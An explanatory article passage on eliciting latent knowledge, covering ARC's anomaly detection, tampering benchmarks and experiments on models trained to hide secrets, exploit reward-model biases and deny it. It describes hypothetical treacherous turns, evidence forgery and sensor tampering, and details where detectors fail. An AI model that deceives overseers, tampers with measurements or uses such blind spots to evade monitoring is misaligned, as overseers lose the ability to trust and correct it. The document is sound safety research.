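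Leike's plan also requires people to recognise good alignment research, which he says is often hard because there is no answer key. He acknowledges that a capable model might hide small security flaws in its work and later exploit them. He replies that an equally capable AI monitor should catch the flaws, as long as detecting them is easier than creating them and developers can get the monitor to use all its abilities. Developers would then need the monitor to report what it found even when nobody could check the report, which is the problem ELK is meant to solve.

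## Could bad outcomes be flagged without an answer in words?

The vault's overseers may be able to reject the photograph plan without being told where the diamond is. A warning that the camera would be showing a diamond for an unusual reason would be enough. In November 2022, Christiano proposed looking for such a warning inside the predictor, an approach the Alignment Research Center calls mechanistic anomaly detection. "Mechanistic" refers to the steps by which a model produces an output, and an anomaly is a case in which those steps differ from the ones that usually produce that output.

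Unlike a reporter trained on people's answers, a detector that compares mechanisms gets no reward for imitating people. By late 2022, ARC had shifted almost entirely to this approach.

### The normal reason

Developers start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and they are sure nobody tampered with anything. The predictor's videos of these cases share a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, different cameras show it from consistent angles, and it barely changes from one frame to the next.

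The developers then look for an explanation of why the predictor produces this pattern. ARC wants the explanation to be based on the network's weights and inputs. For example, the predictor might compute that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. Saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts isn't enough, because that is just as true when the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a photograph.

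For a new plan, the developers test whether the same explanation still accounts for the predicted video. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, as with the carefully matched chair described earlier, but the explanation fails because the diamond's atoms have been replaced. The explanation also fails for the photograph, because the light no longer comes from the pedestal.

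Christiano argues that the normal explanation for why the diamond appears on camera would fail even if a robber swapped in a replica that was exact down to the last atom. A diamond normally lasts because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms. The swap is an enormous disturbance that someone designed to end in the same arrangement. If a robber did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that he hadn't stolen it.

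Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, which would be the wrong test here. It could flag a bizarre plan that leaves the diamond safe and miss a series of routine commands that covers the lens.

### From an explanation to a flag

The diamond may appear safe for many normal reasons, and the training set may include a few cases of tampering. ARC's post therefore sketches a cautious rule. Developers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of training cases due to tampering. They accept any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. A new plan passes only if every accepted set also explains the plan's predicted video.

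Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 0.1% and the diamond appeared safe in training for these reasons:

- Nobody touched it: 70%.
- A barred door kept the robber out: 29.91%.
- A trap caught the robber: 0.04%.
- Somebody tampered with the camera and the developers missed it: 0.05%.

An acceptable set can leave out tampering and still explain 99.95% of the cases. Since that set doesn't explain the photograph plan's video, the detector flags the plan. No acceptable set can leave out the barred door, so barring the door passes. But an acceptable set can also leave out the trap, so the detector flags the trap. If traps had accounted for 5% of the cases, the trap would have passed.

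The planner then picks the plan with the best camera score among those without a flag.

| Plan | Chance the camera shows the diamond | Flag if traps were common in training | Flag if traps were rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the door | 0.80 | No | No |
| Trap the robber | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Put up a picture | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan chosen** | | Trap | Bar the door |

In the good case, the flag separates the trap from the picture, which a fixed penalty on incomprehensible plans could not do. A false alarm lowers the diamond's chance of surviving from 0.95 to 0.80. The overseers also learn less from a flag than from an honest answer, because they find out that something is unusual about the trap and the picture but not which of the two would lose the diamond.

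Some false alarms would occur even on familiar cases. If a billion equally common mechanisms kept the diamond looking the same and ε were one in a billion, an acceptable set could leave out any one of them. Christiano considers this manageable because developers could make ε smaller or ask the AI for a mix of plans that work for the usual variety of reasons.

He hopes the same method would catch a treacherous turn. A model that gives honest forecasts during training in order to survive might later give false ones to help a rebellion. Different mechanisms would then account for its outputs. If the method detected the change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it, unless a single bad output had already caused a catastrophe.

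### Harmless novelty

The false alarm about the trap is a serious problem because people want a capable AI partly to find solutions they haven't seen before. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a brilliant defence and a faked picture are both new reasons for the diamond to appear safe.

Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that alone makes both the camera and the plate readings look normal, however the AI defended it. A robber who takes the diamond has to fake both the picture and the weight. The detector would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each reading under the new plan but explains as little as possible of why the two readings agree.

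If a plan uses a clever defence, any such explanation has to include the step from the defence to a safe diamond. In the training cases, the readings also agree because the diamond is safe, so the safe diamond explains the agreement and the detector passes the plan. If a plan fakes the readings, an explanation can include the faked picture and weight but leave out why they match, so the detector flags the plan. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

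David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that anyone can make this distinction. His series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), explains why he became very sceptical of ARC's plans. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as the usual reason the diamond is safe while still flagging a faked picture. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a different kind of drill, though his colleagues expected them only in stranger cases.

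ARC's later answer was to look for contradictions between sensor readings, which half-finished tampering tends to leave. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the camera and the plate will both show that it is gone. After half of a tampering plan, the camera may show a diamond while the plate registers nothing. A detector could run the predictor on partial versions of a plan and flag the plan if the predicted readings for any version contradicted each other.

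Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several gaps. An AI that hires people to do the tampering may leave no half-finished version to find, because they fake everything if hired and nothing otherwise. The test can also flag an honest plan. If a robber tries to fake both sensors and the AI protects both, carrying out only half of the AI's plan leaves one sensor unprotected. The robber then fakes that sensor, and the two readings contradict each other. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

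He also questions whether a treacherous turn could be caught this way. A model that always does whatever will bring it more power later is, in a sense, still acting for its usual reason when it turns on people. A definition of "usual reason" narrow enough to exclude this might also flag many innocent actions.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Flags would also fail if a predictor could reach the same output by two mechanisms that no practical computation can distinguish. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility with a test for prime numbers.

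The Fermat test on a number *n* checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*, where *a* is a smaller number picked at random. Every prime passes. Almost all other numbers fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each of these primes gives 2, 10 and 16, and 561 passes because all three divide 560.

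Suppose someone uses the test to search for a large prime with an extra property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers. The search may return a Carmichael number instead, just as the vault's search may return tampering.

Better tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a true example of mechanisms that nobody can tell apart, and ARC didn't have one. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast test without this flaw, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the better one automatically. Gradient descent might similarly find a good predictor without anyone being able to find the matching detector. The post's author guessed about a 20% chance that a precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

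If it is false, training a reporter won't help either. Even if developers rewarded honesty perfectly, gradient descent can't produce a reporter that recognises tampering if no practical computation can do so. Studying the model's internals would fail for the same reason. This would be strange, because the predictor would forecast the faked picture correctly and yet, in some sense, not know that it was fake.

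The post suggests making the sensors so secure that protecting the diamond is easier than fooling them, although ARC is uneasy about relying on this if the most capable systems would tamper whenever they could. Another option is to make the sensors secure enough that nobody could fool them by accident. The detector would then look for signs of a deliberate attempt in the planner, which might have to distinguish the two mechanisms even if the predictor didn't. The post also suggests that developers try to define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that theirs does.

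### What counts as an explanation, and ARC's work in 2026

This approach assumes that developers can find explanations of what a network does, and nobody yet has a method that works on large models. ARC doesn't expect proofs, because a realistic predictor is far too complicated. It has been trying to formalise heuristic arguments, a weaker kind of reasoning that further arguments can overturn. An explanation also has to consist of separate mechanisms that developers can include or leave out. If an explanation could arbitrarily separate individual good and bad cases, the test for a normal reason would be meaningless.

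Matolcsi raised a difficulty about facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" simply because people write it that way. But a method that treats this as a brute fact might also treat "this model behaves well when asked" as one, and a treacherous model could then go undetected.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its position had changed. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a reasonable answer to what should be explained, but it doesn't solve the problem of harmless novelty.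 In an earlier reply, another ARC researcher had listed false alarms among the most worrying objections.

ARC now concentrates on the more basic problem of finding explanations. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its research, describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. People can estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs, and the conjecture is that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well. ARC has been working on this with simple networks whose weights are random, which are very different from a predictor that can model a robbery.

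In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is back as executive director, describes ARC's agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and says that if the project fails, there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations would let developers reward a good-looking result according to what caused it, but ARC hasn't spent much time on that step recently.

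### The measurement tampering benchmark

Researchers can test simpler detectors without a theory of explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, provides four sets of examples for this purpose. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether something happened. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the rest they are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no".

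| Examples | What the measurements check | How they can all be wrong | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a vault in a short Python program | The program changes the functions that report them | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
| Stories | Whether an AI made its target profit, according to a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | The AI forges the evidence | 3,825 |
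| Text properties | Whether a text met a condition, judging by edits the condition would trigger | Other conditions trigger similar edits | 5,313 |
| Programs | Whether a program is correct, judging by tests | A faulty program passes every test | 113,560 |

In one vault program, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code makes the vault report a diamond's shine and print the word "Diamond". One of the faulty programs should add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

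The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn them into detectors without using the true answers. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

One of the more successful methods trained a probe to distinguish the model's internal activity on trusted examples from its activity on examples where the measurements contradicted each other. The hope was that the probe would also flag cases where tampering had falsified every measurement. This resembles ARC's idea about half-finished tampering.

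The method did best on the stories and clearly beat simple methods on the text properties, but in both cases it did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers. Four methods beat the simple ones on the vault programs, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close these four came to the trained detector.

On the program tests, the simple methods did better than the new ones, and even training on the true answers gave poor results. The model also predicted the tests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual measurements compared with 0.97 in the vault, so a detector had less information to use.

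These were early experiments on small models. The researchers built the tampering into the examples, and no model had learned to tamper to earn a reward. The results show that people can sometimes use a model's internal activity to tell a real success from a fake one, even without labelled fakes.

### Detectors on models trained to make mistakes

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many more detectors. They adapted an earlier study in which models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. A detector could do well on the original data just by recognising Alice's name, so they used 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the names in Alice's role, then tested them on hard questions with other names from both roles.

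Most of the detectors measured how far a model's internal activity was from its usual range on the trusted questions. This is an easier substitute for ARC's proposal, since it detects unusual activity without explaining what normally happens. The table shows the average AUROC score across detectors and the best detector's score on some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
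|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detectors scored low for Llama on the population and sentiment questions, even though Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently there, so there was a difference to detect. A detector that works on arithmetic may therefore not work on other tasks.

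On a set of science questions, the best score with Mistral was only 0.64. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. This unintended difference may have made honest answers to the hard questions look unusual too, much as a new kind of defence might look unusual in the vault.

Some results on telling mechanisms apart are encouraging. The strongest detector on Mistral averaged 0.93 even on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so it must have been picking up something other than the answer. But the model had learned to sort the names into two groups. The detector may have reacted to the kind of name rather than the faulty reasoning, and a plan to fool the vault's camera would have no such label.

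That detector had also seen the test questions, though without labels showing which were anomalous. Detectors that had seen only trusted questions averaged at most 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Overseers face this harder case when they have to catch a bad action the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues think their methods may be useful when the stakes are low, such as for choosing which training episodes to investigate or discard. A search through millions of plans would easily find tampering that such a detector misses.

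Using several detectors together may not help much. Scores from two methods that read a model's internal activity had a correlation of 0.97, so the methods mostly failed on the same tasks. Their correlation with methods that estimated how parts of the network affected its answer was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

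## Have experiments got models to reveal what they know?

Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reveal facts that the models wouldn't state when asked, but the researchers nearly always knew those facts already. How well such a result applies to the vault problem depends on where the model's knowledge came from, because a fact that researchers planted may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training. Researchers also need a way to check the fact, or they can't tell whether their method worked. And since ELK is supposed to improve decisions, the fact should change somebody's judgment of an action.

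### Looking for knowledge without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without supplying any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity on both. It then trains a probe to turn that activity into two probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

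(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 twice scores 0.25. Researchers hoped that few things in a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can perfectly satisfy the training objective of contrast-consistent search. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Its score would be zero, the best possible, even though its outputs don't depend on the correct answer.

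The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers therefore tested the method on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes could normally distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers ended half the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", the probes did no better than chance on the reviews, and many detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying what someone called Alice thought of the review, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion.

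This is a simple case of the confusion that worries ELK researchers, because the method can't distinguish a model's own conclusions from its representation of what someone else believes.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. They combined eight base models with 12 sets of questions to make 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly for Alice and followed a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Johnston and colleagues later used the same split between Alice and Bob to test anomaly detectors.

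The main test imitated a situation in which overseers can check only easy cases. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the questions did not also go from easy to hard, the best probe recovered 89%.

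These probes learned from correct labels. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. The method is intended for the second case, where nobody has sorted the questions into reliable and unreliable. Its results also depended on wording. With one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% when every question followed the same template and nothing when the templates varied.

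The labelled probes can go wrong too, because the correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's questions, and a probe could learn to detect either. When moved to Bob's questions, probes of the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, but probes of later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

Mallen and colleagues taught each model both the correct answers and Bob's mistakes, and a single name in the prompt determined which the model gave. Other researchers have since studied models that hide a fact even when asked about it directly, and methods that can express that fact in words.

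### Models with planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.
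- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a woman, or in some copies a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. Some of the techniques that helped the auditor involved changing how the researchers questioned the secret-keeping model, and others involved reading that model's internal activity.

When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the best questioning techniques let the auditor find the hidden instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Reading the model's internal activity also helped in these two cases, but less. Hardly any of the techniques revealed the secret word.

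Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer a direct question without using its secret, so on many runs its activity may contain no trace of the secret. The vault's predictor, by contrast, must somehow take the tampering into account to forecast the faked picture correctly.

An earlier draft of the study shows how planted knowledge can mislead researchers. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it in the models' activity. Reading that activity therefore worked unrealistically well on the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation.

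### Training one model to read another

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record activations from the original, scale them to match the size of the copy's own, and add them to the copy's activations at marked places in its prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as "Is this statement true?"

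The oracle is the closest thing in these experiments to ARC's reporter. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it had to say what instructions the original model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it had to supply the words before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations. Nobody has to write answers for this last kind, so developers can produce as many examples as they like.

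The oracles' training included no activations from models with planted secrets. Even so, they found the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. They also matched or beat the best questioning technique on two of the three kinds of secret.

The researchers then trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave each model only a person's name, and asked the oracle about things like the person's favourite food. Oracles for the three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. But the openly available models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Their knowledge may have been too brittle for a fair test, since they did little better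 than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form.

An oracle can also answer correctly from its own reconstruction of the text the original model was reading, much as a human simulator answers from the video. Researchers call this text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make it less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone, but possible from the model's activity at the cut.

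This new training data produced the largest single improvement. Together with several smaller changes, it raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a benchmark where chance is 0. The answers became more specific, but Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and report that their oracles still often make things up.

Asking repeatedly helps filter out invented answers. In a secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An overseer could accept losing the other cases if she had a safe plan for them. But checking for agreement mainly removes random guesses, so a reporter that always says what people would believe would pass every time.

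### Falsehoods that nobody planted for an experiment

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had already trained them to give false answers. Models from Chinese companies often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they learned the facts in ordinary training and later learned to suppress them.

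The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept the 100 that a censored model answered least accurately. They tuned their techniques on ten of these and tested them on the other 90, checking the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The facts came from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and another model verified them. The main tests used two versions of Qwen3, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

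Three approaches most reliably produced more truthful answers: changing the format of the conversation, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and training it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest also worked on the much larger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. None got rid of every false answer.

The researchers also asked each censored model to judge whether its own answers were true. It detected its false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. Apparently, learning to give a false answer hadn't taught the model to call that answer true when asked about it separately.

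This is better evidence than a planted secret, because nobody designed the model for the test. But many people know the suppressed facts and have written them down. One of the more effective techniques is to have the model write in the voice of an unbiased source. The model may then be reporting its own conclusions or predicting what such a source would say, and on these questions the answers would be the same.

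### Training a model to report on itself

AI companies have also trained models to admit misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model writes a confession after its answer. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the answer did, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The paper also describes a study in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden objectives. Anthropic found that general honesty training can improve such admissions.

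Dietz and colleagues put their honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter stays off while the model answers, so training the reviewer can't change how the model normally behaves. The researchers then switch the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer and ends the review with "pass" or "fail".

The researchers designed their training data to stop the reviewer from becoming a human simulator. If somebody who saw only the answer could have written the example reviews, the model might learn to imitate that person. So the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct. For an essay review, the second set might include an instruction not to upset the student. Claude saw both answers and knew which instructions had produced each one, so its reviews could include information that an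 outside reader lacked.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favoured answers that mentioned a country's population, even when it was irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
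| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model itself, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary compares the 96% with a figure near zero, but the outside reviewer's 72.2% is the more informative comparison. Even that reviewer was at a disadvantage, because nobody had told it about the invented biases. The model with the adapter knew them from its earlier training and could have spotted them just by reading the text. Giving an outside reviewer a list of the biases would show how much of the improvement came from knowing them in advance.

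The best version also kept the adapter on while the model reread its answer, so the model wasn't working from exactly the same activity that had produced the answer. When the researchers preserved the original activity, the average fell to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. The experiment is good evidence that the model disclosed what it had learned about the biases, but weaker evidence that it reported what it was doing as it wrote.

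The reviewer was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, even an honest reviewer would have no hidden knowledge to report.

### Telling the model how good its judge is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to address the weakness of training on approval by including in each training example a description of the judge whose feedback the model will get. After training, developers describe a better judge than any the model has met and hope it will act as that judge would want. This resembles Christiano's 2014 proposal, in which an AI predicts how its human overseer would rate an action after long thought. In the vault example, the description might say that the overseers know everything the model knows.

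In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The number *s* measured how much the judge liked agreement:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt expressed it as a "suggestibility" of 33% to 100%. The test prompt set suggestibility to 0%. The model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. These figures are averages over nine training runs, three of which failed to learn the pattern.

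The rewards explain why the labels could help. When *s* is below 1, as it was in half the training range, pointing out a wrong answer earns more reward than agreeing with it. Averaged over the whole range, the two responses earn the same, so a model trained without labels has no reason to prefer honesty. A model trained with labels could learn when honesty earned more reward and extend that pattern to 0%.

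For this to work in the vault example, some overseers would have to catch the tampering during training, and the labels would have to identify those overseers. If a trick fooled every overseer, tampering would earn the higher reward under every label the model had seen.

The other experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four political viewpoints, with each viewpoint labelled. When the researchers asked for an unbiased response, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. But before any of this training, it scored 82.0%. The labels limited the damage done by biased data, but the experiment doesn't show that they brought out any knowledge the original model had but didn't express.

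Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might give little weight to a description of a judge it considers implausible. The method also gives overseers no new facts, so if it worked in the vault, they would get a better plan but couldn't tell that it was better.

### Why planted secrets are easier to recover

Secrets deliberately trained into a model are useful for ruling out elicitation methods. If a method can't recover the word "gold" from a model trained to hint at it, it probably won't recover something people have no word for.

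Successful experiments are harder to interpret. Researchers plant a secret by training the model on text, so it learns the secret in human concepts, with no ontology mismatch to overcome. They also teach the model to conceal the secret with a short extra round of training, so it may still reveal the secret when asked in some ways. The vault's predictor just produces videos and need not be concealing anything, and nobody knows how to train a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out.

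Researchers who know the secret can also adjust their method until it works. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. Dietz and colleagues tried two to four instructions for each version of their reviewer and reported the best. This is normal practice, but overseers who don't know the answer can't do it.

High accuracy on checkable questions has a similar limit. Suppose a reporter is equally likely to be a direct translator or a human simulator, and either kind would get 99% of checkable questions right. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the direct translator by 0.99/0.99, which is 1, so the odds are still even after 10,000 correct answers.

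Researchers can get stronger evidence from questions that would fool ordinary evaluators. If a reporter simulating those evaluators would be right only 20% of the time, a correct answer multiplies by about five the odds that the reporter is reporting what the model knows rather than simulating them. But the answer is evidence only against simulation of those evaluators, because a reporter that simulates the researchers, who know the answers, would also get these questions right.

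The 2026 theorems about goal misgeneralisation describe the same difficulty as it arises in training. Experiments can still provide indirect evidence. For example, researchers could train reporters on labels from people who know less and less, test every reporter on the same hard questions, and see whether honesty declines as the gap in knowledge between the labellers and the model grows. A slow decline would be encouraging, though researchers would still have to extrapolate to questions that nobody can check.

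### The experiment that is still missing

None of the experiments in this section follows the whole path from a hidden fact to a better-approved action.

| Experiment | Where the hidden knowledge came from | How researchers knew the truth | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Training on correct answers | Labelled questions | A probe's score |
| Secret elicitation | Planted | They chose the secrets | An auditor's guess |
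| Activation oracles | Mostly planted | They chose the secrets or had labels | An oracle's answer |
| Censored models | Ordinary training | Facts from an uncensored model | The model's answers and its judgments of them |
| Split personality training | Planted, in the main test | Known invented biases | A verdict on an answer already given |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Arithmetic from ordinary training, in one test | Simple sums | The model's answer, but nobody received a report |

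Split personality training produces a report but doesn't use it to decide what the model may do, while evaluation-conditioned training changes the model's behavior without producing a report. An experiment that combined the two could build on Wen and colleagues' programming study, in which people approved faulty programs because their tests didn't reveal the faults.

Researchers would simulate a company network and train a model to predict what happens when someone changes the network's software. The model would learn from the results of many changes, so researchers would not have to plant a secret in it. They would then train a reporter to answer questions about changes simple enough for the overseers to check.

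Next, the overseers would judge harder changes before anyone made them. The researchers would divide them at random into four groups:

1. The first group gets no report.
2. The second gets the reporter's answers.
3. The third gets equally fluent answers from a model trained to say what the overseers would believe anyway.
4. The fourth gets the true answers from the simulation.

The researchers would carry out each group's approved changes in separate copies of the network and measure how well they turned out. Let *V* be the average result for a group. The reporter's contribution is then

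(*V*_reporter − *V*_none) / (*V*_truth − *V*_none)

In the vault example, using the earlier invented numbers, overseers with no report choose the picture and get 0.05, while overseers who know the truth choose the trap and get 0.95. If the reporter's answers led overseers to bar the door, they would get 0.80. That would close 0.75 of the 0.90 gap, so the reporter's contribution would be about 83%. The experiment needs the third group because any confident report might make people more decisive. If that group did as well as the second, the improvement wouldn't come from anything the reporter had translated.

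The last step is to optimise against the overseers' judgments, because developers would use them that way. The researchers would train an evaluator on each group's ratings and have a planner search for the highest-scoring change among ten candidates, then a thousand, then a hundred thousand. If the reports improved the results with ten candidates but not with a hundred thousand, the planner would probably have found changes that the reporter described wrongly.
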